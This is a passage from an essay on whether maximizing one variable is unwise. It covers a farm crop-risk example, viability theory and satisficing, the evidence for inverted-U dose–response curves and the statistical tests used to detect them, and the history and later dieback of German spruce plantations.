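This kind of uncertainty gives Bateson a first reply to the objection. Suppose a farm can't store anything and won't survive a year in which it harvests less than 3. One crop yields 10 but has a one-in-ten chance each year of failing completely. A hardier crop always yields 6.

| Share of land in the first crop | Good year | Bad year | Average | Chance of surviving 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
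| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| A quarter | 7 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 1 |
| Half | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 1.5 | 8.25 | 0.12 |
| All | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.12 |

A farmer who maximizes the average harvest will plant only the first crop and will probably lose the farm within twenty years, since the chance of twenty good years in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Adding survival to the objective changes the answer from this extreme to a moderate one, which is to plant half the land with each crop.

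Planting only half the land in the first crop can be the better plan even if the farmer doesn't value survival for its own sake. Suppose the farmer wants only the largest total harvest over 20 years, and a farm that has failed produces nothing more. The expected total is 79 with all the land in the first crop and 150 with half. The riskier plan is slightly ahead over four years, by 31 to 30, but behind from the fifth year on. The apparent conflict between maximizing and moderation comes from counting too few years, so this case supports the economist's view.

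But the economist's solution requires the farmer to know about the risk. The first crop has a 35% chance of going ten years without failing. A farmer with ten such years on record would estimate its average yield at 10 and see no danger. Even an objective that included both yield and survival would lead this farmer to plant only that crop.

The half-and-half plan also leaves no margin in a bad year. It produces exactly 3, so the farm fails if the hardy crop does slightly worse than usual or the household needs slightly more. Maximizing the average harvest subject to a limit has pushed the farm to that limit, which is what Bateson meant by an uptight variable. With only a quarter of the land in the first crop, the average harvest would fall by 0.75, but the farm would have a margin of 1.5 in bad years. The economist can add the margin to the objective too, but someone must again estimate how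 wrong the figures might be in order to choose its size.

### Goals as regions

A second reply is that some goals have no best point. Ashby's limits on blood glucose define such a goal, and so does the Balinese village's rule against selling at a loss, which sets only a lower limit.

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin built viability theory around such goals. The theory starts from a set of acceptable states and looks for those from which at least one course of action will keep the system acceptable indefinitely. These states form the viability kernel. The kernel can be smaller than the set of acceptable states, because a system may be within its limits when no action can keep it there. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and 36 metres from 24 metres per second. If the car is 30 metres from a cliff, it is still on the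 road at either speed, but it is in the kernel only at the lower one.

On the farm, every plan with no more than half the land in the first crop is viable. The economist can also treat this as a maximization problem by scoring each viable plan 1 and every other plan 0. But all viable plans then score equally, so the farmer has no reason to increase the first crop's share from a quarter of the land to a half. Adding a second aim, such as a larger harvest, creates the pressure towards the limit of one half.

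Regions lose some of this advantage when the farmer can't be sure of staying inside them. A farmer who wants the highest possible chance of remaining viable can always use more resources to raise it, say from 99.9% to 99.99%. To avoid this, the farmer has to decide what chance is high enough. AI agents with bounded goals face the same difficulty.

The economist's method of turning goals into functions also reaches a limit when some options can't be ranked. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, describes such cases using "maximal" and "optimal" in a technical sense unrelated to Bateson's. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. In Sen's example, a man named Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand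 people elsewhere. If, after careful thought, Ashraf can't say that stopping either attack is at least as good as stopping the other, both choices are maximal and neither is optimal. He can still reasonably choose either of them over anything worse.

No single numerical scale can represent Ashraf's values, because for any two numbers, either they are equal or one is larger. A function could rank one of his choices at the top, but that ranking would be one he rejects. The same may be true of a planner choosing between two policies that rule out different future options. Bateson's remark about calcium and vitamins is not enough to establish such a case, because a choice between things with no common unit can still be easy. Sen gives the example of someone who loves bananas and hates apples.

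### Good enough

The third reply concerns how people choose. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, the philosopher Michael Byron explains how Simon's 1955 model simplified the theory of choice. A maximizer has to give every possible outcome a numerical value and weight it by its probability. Simon's chooser only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then picks an action that can lead only to satisfactory ones. When the options are not all in view, the chooser can use the same standard to decide when to stop looking. Someone buying wine for dinner, for example, can take the first bottle that is good enough.

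If a harvest of 3 is satisfactory, Simon's rule allows the farmer to plant up to half the land with the first crop. The farmer has to know that this crop can fail, but doesn't need to know how often. The rule would not protect a farmer who had never heard of a failure.

Satisficing is not necessarily moderate either. In an example of Byron's, a gambler at the races is satisfied by winning more than $100, or by losing $10 because the loss at least comes with some excitement. Winning $50 or not betting would be unsatisfactory. Simon's rule then selects a $10 bet on a horse at 24 to 1, because either result would be satisfactory. Byron also reports the philosopher David Schmidtz's objection that nothing in the idea of satisficing requires the satisfactory amount to be moderate. A person might, for example, be satisfied with three dozen cookies.

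Defenders of maximizing reply to Simon that searching takes time and effort, so a person who accounts for both may do best by stopping early. *We Are Optimizers* argues similarly that satisficing can contribute to the best overall result, and that Simon's complaint applies only to an unrealistically demanding idea of optimizing. Metapsychology's *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of Byron's collection, gives the example of Kate, who has finished a good dinner and turns down a chocolate. If she is watching her weight, she is choosing what is best for her overall, even though she may look content with less.

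The philosopher Michael Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, argued that a reasonable person might turn down a better option even when it is readily available. He noted that this goes further than Simon, whose satisficers never do so. Simon wrote of a firm with several acceptable alternatives that "it will choose the best of those known to be available". Slote's example is an office worker in mid-afternoon with a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The worker would enjoy a snack and isn't dieting or busy, but he doesn't take one because he is fine as he is.

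A critic could say that the worker doesn't see the snack as a good thing at that moment. Slote therefore gave an example with more at stake. A person in a fairy tale is granted one wish and asks for enough money to keep the family comfortable for life, while admitting that more would have made them better off. The critic could again suggest a hidden reason, such as fear of being corrupted by wealth. Slote agreed that some people have such reasons, but saw no grounds for assuming that everyone who makes a modest wish does.

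Byron explains why this position is puzzling. Suppose I have a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and, all things considered, I now prefer the Zinfandel. If my preference already includes every reason I have, it is hard to see what reason could be left for opening the Shiraz. Byron (1998), in *Satisficing and optimality*, argued that anyone who holds the common view that rationality is only a matter of finding means to given ends can't consistently allow merely satisfactory means. Slote's defenders can reply that reason, like morality, imposes limited duties, and that a person may stop once these are met. Slote (2009), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, acknowledges that many economists and philosophers accept satisficing only as part of a larger effort to maximize.

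Bateson's argument doesn't depend on Slote's version. The office worker who leaves the snack gives up a pleasure for no further purpose. Bateson wanted people to limit one variable for the sake of the whole system, which is closer to the example of Kate and her weight, and the economist can fairly describe that as maximizing something larger.

### Risks that nobody has listed

The economist's description helps only someone who can say what the larger objective includes. The farmer with ten good harvests on record can't add crop failure to the objective, because nothing has suggested that the crop might fail. This farmer might still plant half the land with the hardy crop, only because neighbours have grown it for longer. That precaution reduces the harvest from 10 to 8 whenever the first crop succeeds, but it saves the farm if that crop fails one year in ten. The farmer can work out the size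 of the reduction but doesn't know how likely the crop is to fail.

An economist could also include the farmer's distrust of the list of risks in the objective, as a penalty for relying heavily on anything new. The farmer's choice would again be the maximum of a function, so there is no formal difference between an optimum and a maximum. But the size of the penalty would depend on how much the farmer distrusts the list, which can't be calculated from harvest records. In practice, a farmer who plants the highest-yielding crop because the known risks are small will act differently from one who holds back because the list may be incomplete. Bateson's advice is useful to the second farmer, though Bateson doesn't say how much land to hold back.

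It is also less general than he made it sound. Extreme values are often risky because nobody has experience of them, as with a horse of twice the normal size. But in a valley where every farm has grown a single crop for centuries, planting half the land with something else would be the untested course. A mixture of two crops also doesn't help in a drought that kills both.

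## Evidence that too much of a good thing does harm

A farmer who avoids an extreme in case it carries risks nobody has identified gives up part of the harvest in most years. Whether that is sensible depends partly on how often extremes do harm. Bateson thought they always do in biology, but toxicologists, psychologists and ecologists have looked for inverted U's (curves that rise and then fall) and found them less often than he would have expected.

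Like his calcium example, their studies bear on the harm that an excess does. The ones described here didn't measure its effect on flexibility.

### Why a curve turns down

An inverted U appears when a benefit has diminishing returns and a cost eventually grows faster than the benefit. Suppose x units of something bring a benefit of 6√x and a cost of x. The net value is then

V(x) = 6√x − x

V, the benefit minus the cost, rises from 5 at 1 unit to 8 at 4 units and 9 at 9 units. It then falls to 8 at 16 units, 5 at 25 and zero at 36. The benefit never stops rising, but going from 9 units to 16 adds 6 to the benefit and 7 to the cost.

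The peak's position depends on the size of the cost. If each unit costs 0.1 instead of 1, the best amount is 900 units, so someone who can never get more than 100 can treat more as always better. If the total cost is 3√x, each added unit adds less cost than the one before, and the net value, also 3√x, rises forever. So a cost doesn't guarantee a downturn, and a downturn matters in practice only if people can reach it.

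### Nutrients and poisons

Essential nutrients are the clearest cases. People need selenium, but amounts only a few times larger than they need can harm them. The United States recommends that adults get 55 micrograms a day and sets an upper limit of 400. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority set its upper limit at 255, largely because men in one trial who took an extra 200 micrograms a day lost hair more often than men who took a placebo. Like Ashby's limits on blood glucose, though, these figures mark only the edges of a range.

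Hormesis, in which a low dose of a harmful agent stimulates an organism and a high dose inhibits it, would extend the pattern to poisons. Its leading advocate, the toxicologist Edward Calabrese, came across it as a student in the 1960s, when a chemical meant to stunt peppermint plants made them grow better at a low dose.

Calabrese and Linda Baldwin later estimated how common this is in *The Frequency of U-Shaped Dose Responses in the Toxicological Literature* (2001). They screened 20,285 articles, and only about 1% contained experiments that met their standards for detecting a U-shaped response, which included testing enough low doses. Of the 668 dose-response relationships in those articles, 245 (37%) met their criteria for hormesis. That is too many to dismiss as a curiosity, but most of the relationships did not meet the criteria, even in studies designed well enough to detect hormesis.

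Critics of hormesis have mainly objected to the assumption that a dose which stimulates an organism also benefits it. Kristina Thayer and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Flaws of Hormesis for Public Health Decisions* (2005) that a dose may improve one measure of health while worsening another, and that people differ in sensitivity. Rats that ate dioxin, for example, developed fewer tumours of the breast and uterus but more of the liver, so a researcher who counted only breast tumours would have called dioxin protective. This is a serious objection to relaxing pollution limits, but a weaker one to hormesis as a biological finding, because a low dose can make a plant grow faster whether or not the plant benefits overall.

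### The mice behind the law of arousal

Psychology's best-known inverted U is the Yerkes-Dodson law. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Figure 4.9 The Yerkes-Dodson Law*, gives the usual version, in which performance improves as arousal (roughly, how alert or keyed up someone is) increases to an optimal level, and gets worse beyond that level.

The experiment behind the Yerkes-Dodson law measured how quickly mice learned under different strengths of electric shock. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) trained 40 mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where a mouse got a shock if it started to enter. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it had gone three days without a mistake. The researchers counted the tests it needed before its errors stopped.

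Yerkes and Dodson expected stronger shocks to make mice learn faster until the shocks became injurious. But in their first set of experiments, the mice needed an average of more than 187 tests with a weak shock, 80 with a medium one and 155 with a strong one. They then made the boxes easier to tell apart and tried five strengths. From weakest to strongest, the averages were 82.5, 65, 50, 55 and 42.5 tests, so the strongest shock worked best and there was no inverted U. When they made the boxes very hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with the second weakest of four shocks, and stronger shocks again slowed learning.

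Yerkes and Dodson concluded that the strength of shock that produces the fastest learning falls as the task gets harder. They were confident that strong enough shocks would slow learning on the easy task too, but they didn't test this because they didn't want to injure the animals.

The groups were very small, with four mice at each shock strength in the first two sets and two in the third. On the easy task, the averages for the weakest and strongest shocks differed by 40 tests. But two females that both received the weakest shock needed 150 and 70 tests, a difference of 80.

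In *Yerkes-Dodson* (1994), Teigen traced how this result became a law about human performance. The idea of arousal didn't exist in 1908. Psychologists adopted it in the 1950s, and later writers replaced the shock with motivation, anxiety or stress, and learning with performance of almost any kind. Most also merged the three curves into one, which removed the finding that the best level depends on the task. Also in 1994, the psychologist Günther Bäumler reanalysed the original data and found that the support for the claims based on them was doubtful.

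In *En artikkel for alle årstider* (2017), Teigen looked up the more than 200 works that had cited his criticism of the law and found that most of them misrepresented it too. Many cited it as evidence for the law.

He also explained why the law is hard to refute. If more motivated people perform better, a defender can say they are on the rising side of the curve, and if more anxious people perform worse, the defender can say they are on the falling side. A proper test has to cover both sides with the same measure.

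*Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships between Arousal and Brain Function* acknowledges that the 1908 experiments behind the Yerkes-Dodson law used tiny groups, but lists later replications in cats, rats and people. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, examined the evidence for the law as managers apply it to stress at work and found it inadequate. Both assessments may be right, because an interaction between shock and difficulty in laboratory learning does not establish how much pressure an employer should put on staff.

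### Dopamine and human virtues

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, may explain an inverted U in thinking. Roshan Cools and Mark D'Esposito reviewed the evidence in *Inverted-U-Shaped Dopamine Actions on Human Working Memory and Cognitive Control* (2011), which covers working memory, the ability to keep information in mind for a few seconds while using it. In several experiments, a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors helped people with poor working memory and impaired people with good working memory. Cools and D'Esposito proposed that the first group started with too little dopamine and the second with about enough, so the same dose pushed the second group past the peak.

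This explanation needs an independent measure of where each person starts. Without one, a researcher can place anyone who improves on the left of the peak and anyone who gets worse on the right, which is the flaw Teigen described. In early brain scans of small groups, people with better working memory made more dopamine in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, so memory tests seemed to supply the measure. But Ruben van den Bosch, Cools and colleagues found no such link when they scanned 94 people for a 2023 study, which means a memory score is not a reliable guide to who has too little dopamine. Experiments on monkeys still support the curve, since both too little and too much stimulation of one type of dopamine receptor disrupt working memory.

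Grant and Schwartz (2011) made the widest claim for psychology in *Too Much Of A Good Thing*. They argued that psychologists had overlooked how often a good trait or experience becomes harmful at high levels, and they recommended Aristotle's idea of the mean as a guide to happiness and success. One of their examples was a survey of Australians in their sixties, in which people who did a moderate amount of volunteering reported greater well-being than those who did none or a great deal. The survey couldn't show that the extra hours caused the lower well-being, because people who volunteer almost full time may differ from the others in ways that also affect well-being.

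### When a fitted curve bends but the data don't

Researchers usually test for an inverted U by fitting a quadratic equation, y = a + bx + cx², to their data. They report one if c is negative and statistically significant and the fitted curve peaks within the range of the data. This is a mistake, because a significant c shows only that the relationship bends.

A fitted quadratic can show a decline that isn't in the data. For example, six points might have x values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 and y values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. More x always goes with more y, but the best-fitting quadratic peaks at about x = 26.5 and then falls. A quadratic that rises steeply and then flattens has to turn down eventually, so it can't level off, or keep rising more and more slowly as these points do.

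Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, browsed a dozen or so papers in economics and psychology and found that all of them relied on quadratic regression. Strategy research has had similar problems. *Thinking about U* reviews 110 articles published in a leading strategy journal between 1980 and 2012. Its criticisms include incorrect testing and weak explanations of why the curve should turn.

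Simonsohn (2017) proposed a replacement test in *Two-lines* and published it in a journal the following year. The test divides the data at a breakpoint and fits a separate straight line to the values of x on each side. For an inverted U, the first line must rise and the second must fall, and each slope must be statistically significant. The lines don't have to meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side.

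Choosing the breakpoint is the hard part. According to its documentation, *twolines*, a program that runs the test, first fits a flexible curve and finds its highest or lowest interior point. The program then moves the breakpoint from there to give more data to the line with weaker evidence and less to the other. Simonsohn named this the "Robin Hood" procedure.

Soon after Simonsohn announced the test, a reader, Yair Heller, found a case in which it detected false U's about 20% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%, because the noise was greater in one part of the data than in another. Simonsohn fixed this with standard errors that allow for uneven noise. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who had passed on Heller's message, had a more basic disagreement. In *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)*, Gelman (2017) explained that he doesn't accept the framework of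 hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that both men were using.

Other statisticians test the shape of a curve without fitting straight lines. *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019) covers tests for U shapes and other patterns. Simonsohn objects to flexible curves because a researcher must choose how much to smooth the data, and that choice can determine whether a U appears. The critical bandwidth method, which Kostyshak (2025) discusses, makes the choice part of the test by finding the least smoothing that removes an extra peak or dip. A peak or dip that remains after heavy smoothing is less likely to be noise.

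Several published inverted U's have now been through a two-lines test, with mixed results.

| Claimed inverted U | Result of the test |
|---|---|
| Share of top players and wins in basketball | Significant fall at high values (p = .026) |
| Share of top players and results in soccer | No significant fall (p = .53) |
| Competition and innovation | Significant fall at high values (p < .0001) |
| Use of AI at work and creativity | No significant inverted U (p = .81) |

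The first three results come from Nelson and Simonsohn's 2014 post, which split the data at the peak of the quadratic. Simonsohn later found that this is the least powerful way to choose the breakpoint, so the soccer result should be retested with the newer method. The researchers who did the sports study ran the tests on their own data and agreed to publish the results.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed a survey of 188 workers who had rated their use of AI from 1 to 7, and whose supervisors had rated their creativity. The original article reported that creativity peaked at moderate use. But 38% of the workers had AI-use scores between 1 and 2, where creativity rose steeply, and fewer than 10% had scores between 6 and 7. When Simonsohn removed the workers with the lowest scores but left the data at high use unchanged, the fall in creativity at high use disappeared,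 because the steep rise at low use had made the fitted curve turn down there.

The survey gave no good reason to believe in a decline among heavy users, but it included so few of them that it could easily have missed a real one. The failed test therefore doesn't prove that more is always better.

### Storms, fires and the number of species

The intermediate disturbance hypothesis, a disputed idea in ecology, also describes an inverted U. Made famous by the ecologist Joseph Connell in 1978, it predicts that a place will have the most species when storms, fires and similar events happen moderately often. If they are rare, the strongest competitors crowd out the rest, and if they are constant, only species that grow back quickly survive. The idea resembles Bateson's advice to keep a system flexible by pushing its variables to extremes from time to time.

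In 2001, Robin Mackey and David Currie collected published tests of the prediction that species diversity peaks at intermediate levels of disturbance. Fewer than one in five found such a peak, and the most common result was no significant relationship between disturbance and diversity. Jeremy Fox rejected the hypothesis in a 2013 article, *The Intermediate Disturbance Hypothesis Should Be Abandoned*.

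Fox also attacked the reasoning behind it, the common claim among ecologists that disturbance saves weaker competitors by interrupting the process that would eliminate them. If a forest has 800 trees of a strong species and 200 of a weak one, and a storm kills half of each, the strong species still outnumbers the weak one by four to one and still grows faster. The storm may delay the loss of the weak species, but that species survives only if something else favours it, such as a better ability to colonize bare ground.

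Douglas Sheil and David Burslem replied that Connell had assumed this kind of difference. In a forest with both recently cleared and old patches, good colonizers can live in the cleared patches and good competitors in the old ones. Fox accepted that disturbance can help species coexist in such ways, but denied that this generally makes diversity peak at intermediate levels of disturbance. Connell's mechanism can therefore still work in some forests and reefs, but this doesn't explain why so few studies find the curve.

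### Limits on inputs

The evidence that excess does harm is strongest where experimenters can set the dose and test a wide range, as with nutrients and drugs. It is weaker for personality, work and whole ecosystems, where researchers mostly have to observe existing levels and often have little data at the extremes.

Nobody has drawn a random sample of things that organisms or societies want and counted how many become harmful in excess. The searches by Calabrese and Baldwin and by Mackey and Currie come closest, and in both a minority of relationships had the predicted shape. These results can't refute Bateson's claim that everything has an optimum, because he could always answer that nobody had raised the dose far enough. Yerkes and Dodson gave that answer when their mice showed no downturn on the easy task. The claim is not very useful to a planner, who needs to know whether the downturn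 lies within the range that people will reach.

The best amount also varies. It fell as the mice's task got harder, and it may differ between people with different dopamine levels. A fixed limit that suits the average case can therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

In all these cases, as with the eggs in a nest, the variable with an optimum is an input. The basketball study suggests that beyond some point a team with more stars wins fewer games, but it gives no reason to think that a team can win too often. A league might lose its audience if one team won every game, but then winning would be an input to the league's success, and the evidence would have to come from ticket sales.

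## Scientific forestry: redesigning a forest to fit a simple model

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony began to manage whole forests for timber alone. Their methods later spread to France, British India and the United States. The political scientist James C. Scott made the episode famous in *Seeing Like a State* (2020; first published 1998), which presents it as a parable about power. His central term, legibility, means making a complex reality simple enough for an administration to count and control.

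The case bears more directly on flexibility than studies of selenium or electric shocks, because foresters recorded how the simplified forests grew, and drought, storms and insects later tested how well those forests could cope.

### Counting the trees

Scott relies heavily on the historian Henry Lowood, whose 1990 essay "The Calculating Forester" traces the new methods to cameral science, the training that German states gave their financial officials. These officials wanted to know how much money the state's forests would bring in each year. Foresters had traditionally divided a forest into as many plots as the trees took years to mature, and cut one plot a year. But plots of equal size held very different amounts of wood, so the income was hard to predict.

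Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at a more exact count. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and put a nail of the matching colour in each tree. Subtracting the leftover nails of each colour from the starting number gave the count for each size.

Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained by treating its trunk as a cone. A cone 40 centimetres across at the base and 30 metres high has a volume of about 1.26 cubic metres, so 360 such trees hold about 450 cubic metres. Foresters checked these figures against real trees and compiled yield tables, which listed the wood to expect from a stand of a given age under given growing conditions. With these tables and a few field tests, an official could forecast a forest's income from an office.

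The tables left out everything that brought the state no revenue. They omitted villagers' use of the forest for grazing, firewood, medicines and animal bedding, as well as most of the plants, insects and birds. Scott accepts that all analysis has to leave something out, but he thinks the foresters went further than most because they had the power to change the forest until it resembled their tables.

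### Planting a forest to match

Yield tables are most accurate for trees of the same species and age. Old forests mixed oak, beech, hornbeam and linden of different ages, so foresters cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species and planted large areas at once in straight rows. In Lowood's words, this turned the standard tree "from abstraction to reality". Norway spruce became the favourite because it was hardy, grew fast and produced valuable wood.

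The first crop reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the rotation, the time between planting a stand and felling it. Foresters had seen spruce as a way to restore overused mixed forests, but it made so much money that few of them tried to bring the mixture back. Villagers were worse off from the start, though many kept grazing animals and taking wood illegally.

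Rotations still lasted up to eighty years, and negative feedback works badly with a delay that long, so mistakes were slow to correct. Spruce planted in 1800 would be ready to fell in 1880, and the next crop on the same land in 1960. Foresters could measure growth along the way, but a fault that affected only the second crop might not become clear until they had planted most of the forest the same way.

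### Did the second crop fail?

Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that many single-species stands grew excellently in the first generation and then declined. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, the land dropped by one or two site classes, the grades foresters use for how well trees grow in a place. Plochmann put the loss of production at 20 to 30 per cent.

Scott argues that the first spruces lived off soil that the old forest had built up over centuries. Foresters removed the dead wood and undergrowth that would have replenished it, and the insects, birds and mammals that helped build soil became scarcer.

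This could happen, but there is little evidence that it was widespread. The alarm began with Eilhard Wiedemann's 1923 study of spruce in Saxony's state forests. The British forester Julian Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, reports that researchers blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and intensive management, but that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. His later review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, *Evidence of productivity changes*, adds that subsequent studies did not confirm an extensive problem, and that older research may be biased because foresters mostly compared crops where they already suspected a decline.

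Long-term plots also provide evidence against a general decline. In one area of south-western Sweden, second-generation spruce had produced 40% more wood by age 40 than the first generation had. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2014), in *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, analysed 36 spruce and 22 beech plots, each with trees of a single species and age. Between 1960 and 2000, growth at a given stand age rose by about 10% for spruce and 30% for beech. Their computer model reproduced the increase only when they included both the warmer climate and changes in the air, such as more carbon dioxide and nitrogen.

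Faster growth doesn't prove that the soil is unharmed. If damage to the soil cut growth by 20% while extra nitrogen and warmth raised it by 40%, the stand would still grow 12% faster, since 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. But the plots make it hard to accept Plochmann's figure as a description of the later yields of spruce plantations in general.

### Soil, site and smoke

Pine plantations in South Australia offer a better test of the soil explanation, because foresters there found a decline and then removed its causes. In the 1960s they discovered that the second crop of radiata pine was growing about 30% less than the first, a loss as large as the one Plochmann described. They had been burning the debris left after felling, which destroyed organic matter, and grasses had invaded the cleared ground. Once they kept the debris, controlled the weeds and planted better stock, the second and third crops grew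 substantially better than the first, even though the plantations were still monocultures.

Chinese fir shows a similar pattern. Researchers in China reported that yields fell by about 10% between the first and second crops and by up to another 40% between the second and third. They blamed the loss of nutrients and soil after burning, and recommended ending the burning and applying more phosphorus fertilizer.

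In Swaziland, Evans measured three crops of pine in a 62,000-hectare forest managed as intensively as any. On granite soils, which covered most of the forest, the third crop had 11% more wood per hectare than the second, with no fertilizer. On the phosphate-poor soils that covered about 13% of the forest, yields fell after the first crop and then held steady. All three cases suggest that the soil's original fertility and the amount of organic matter people remove from it affect later yields more than whether the trees are all one species.

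Some of the villagers' own uses of the older forest had been depleting the soil, which complicates Scott's sympathy for it. Raking up leaves for animal bedding also removed nutrients, and FAO lists the end of this practice among the likely reasons European forests now grow faster. Villagers still suffered a real loss when foresters excluded them.

Pollution also damaged forests, separately from simplification. Scott applies the word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, to the worst failures of simplified forests, but it became common in Germany in the 1980s as a name for the harm people feared from acid rain. Pretzsch and colleagues note that acid rain from distant sources may have affected only fairly small areas, mainly mountain tops such as those of the Ore Mountains on Saxony's southern border. Acid rain can also leave trees short of magnesium, which turns their needles yellow. In the state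 of Hesse, this yellowing declined markedly after the mid-1990s. The regional forest research institute, NW-FVA (2022), partly attributes the decline to lower sulphur emissions and to forest owners spreading lime containing magnesium, neither of which required replacing the spruce.

### The spruce dieback since 2018

Pretzsch and colleagues wanted to measure growth, so they excluded plots that storms or bark beetles had damaged. This was a sensible choice, but their results don't measure the risk of losing a whole stand, which matters more to Bateson's argument than a gradual fall in yield.

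Spruce bark beetles breed under a spruce's bark and can kill the tree. A healthy spruce can often repel them with resin, but one short of water produces less. Trees blown down by a storm have almost no defence, so beetles multiply in them and then attack standing trees nearby. Warm summers allow an extra generation. A large stand of mature spruce gives the beetles plenty of suitable trees within a short flight.

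Central Europe had all of these conditions from 2018, when three years of drought followed a severe winter storm. In one north-west German state, 36% of the spruces in the official sample dropped out between one survey and the next, according to NW-FVA (2022). The agriculture ministry, BMEL, recorded a fall in the national death rate for spruce from 4.4% in 2022 to 1.2% in 2023. This fall does not necessarily mean that the remaining trees are healthier, because the most exposed stands tend to die first.

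The Thünen-Institut (2024), the federal institute that analysed Germany's latest national forest inventory, reported timber growth of 9.4 cubic metres per hectare a year, 16% less than in the 2012 inventory. It gave three main causes: damage from storms, drought and beetles; the loss of fast-growing spruce; and the increasing age of the forest. The last cause has nothing to do with monoculture. The stock of standing spruce fell by almost 200 million cubic metres, according to slides from a 2025 talk by the forest scientist Jürgen Bauhus (3N, 2025).

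The damage has continued since the inventory. In *Waldökosystembericht 2026*, Ibisch, Welle and colleagues (2026) compared satellite images from 2017 to 2026 for a network whose supporters include Greenpeace. The broadcaster ZDF reported that the study found at least 600,000 hectares of newly damaged forest (De Boer and Steineke, 2026). Conifers made up 80% of that area, though they cover only about half of Germany's forest.

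It is harder to say how much of this was due to monoculture, because other trees suffered too. The government's 2026 survey of tree crowns, summarized in Deutschlandfunk's *Waldzustandsbericht* (2026), found only one tree in five healthy across all species. The satellite study, however, classed 85% of beech forest as stable.

Foresters had also planted much of the spruce in lowlands that were warmer and drier than its natural range. Spruce is native to central Europe, and *Growth and Assemblage Dynamics of Temperate Forest Tree Species Match Physiological Resilience* describes it as the dominant tree in the moist mixed forests that covered the region after the last ice age. Beetles can devastate natural spruce forests too. From the 1990s they killed thousands of hectares of spruce in the Bavarian Forest National Park, where young trees then grew among the dead ones without planting.

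### Mixtures and monocultures compared

Experiments can separate the effect of mixing species from the effects of site and weather. The largest such experiment with trees is BEF-China, in the hills of Jiangxi province. Huang and colleagues reported its early results in *Science* in 2018, using more than 150,000 trees in plots of one to sixteen species. After eight years, the sixteen-species plots held about 32 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, compared with 12 in the average monoculture.

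But two monocultures of commercial species held about as much as the richest mixtures. The average for monocultures includes slow-growing trees that no timber company would plant alone. If one species yields 10 and another yields 4, a mixture that yields 9 beats their average of 7 by 29%, but the owner would get more wood by planting only the first.

Emily Warner and colleagues found the same difference in a wider synthesis, *Young mixed planted forests store more carbon than monocultures* (2023), which combined 79 comparisons from 21 sites. Mixed forests held 70% more carbon above ground than the average monoculture and 25% more than the best one, but the 25% difference was not statistically significant. Most of the forests were young, so the results provide little evidence about yields at the end of an eighty-year rotation.

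The evidence on disease is more striking, though it comes from rice. In 2000, Zhu and colleagues published a field trial on blast, a fungal disease, in China's Yunnan province. The trial covered every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, with rows of a valuable but susceptible variety planted between rows of resistant hybrids. Compared with plots kept as monocultures, blast on the susceptible variety was 94% less severe in the mixtures, and each clump of it produced 89% more grain. By the end of the trial, farmers had stopped spraying fungicide.

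The distance between susceptible plants was one reason the mixture worked. Another was that the susceptible variety was taller, so in the mixture its upper leaves stood in drier air, where the fungus does less well. A different pair of varieties might therefore not have worked. The farmers also harvested by hand, so they could easily keep the two kinds of grain apart.

Mixing tree species protects against some dangers better than others. Hervé Jactel and colleagues found in a 2017 review that mixed forests often suffer less from insects that specialize in one kind of tree. Adding broadleaved trees to conifers also tends to reduce wind damage. In a drought, though, a mixture may do better or worse than a pure stand, depending on which species compete for water.

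By the inventory's definition, 79% of Germany's forest is already mixed. According to the forest conservation association SDW, a forest counts as mixed if trees of at least two genera each cover at least 10% of the area. A forest that is 90% spruce and 10% beech therefore qualifies, though beetles could still kill most of it.

### The case for spruce

The early foresters believed that wood was running out, and without it people could not heat their homes or smelt ore. Around 1700, mining in Saxony had used up whole forests, according to Forstwirtschaft in Deutschland, a German forestry website. The mining administrator Hans Carl von Carlowitz responded with *Sylvicultura oeconomica* (1713), in which, according to an FAO article, he coined the German word for sustainability.

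Historians disagree about how real the shortage was. Joachim Radkau argued in the 1980s that rulers exaggerated it because it justified their control over the forests. Local shortages could still be severe, since firewood was too heavy to carry far by land. Planting fast-growing trees was a reasonable response to a real shortage or an honest fear of one.

Uniform stands were also cheaper to run, because workers with little training could plant and fell them by following a few rules. Merchants knew what size of log they would get. Even a forester who expected a later loss might have accepted it, because at 3% interest, losing 100 thalers in eighty years is equivalent to losing only about 9 thalers today.

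Evans concludes that well-managed plantations can probably sustain their yield of wood in most places. His conclusion applies only to wood, and he recommends mixed planting where people want other things from the land. Monoculture may well be the best choice in most decades for someone who wants only timber and has a suitable site and a fast-growing species.

### A faulty measure and a loss of flexibility

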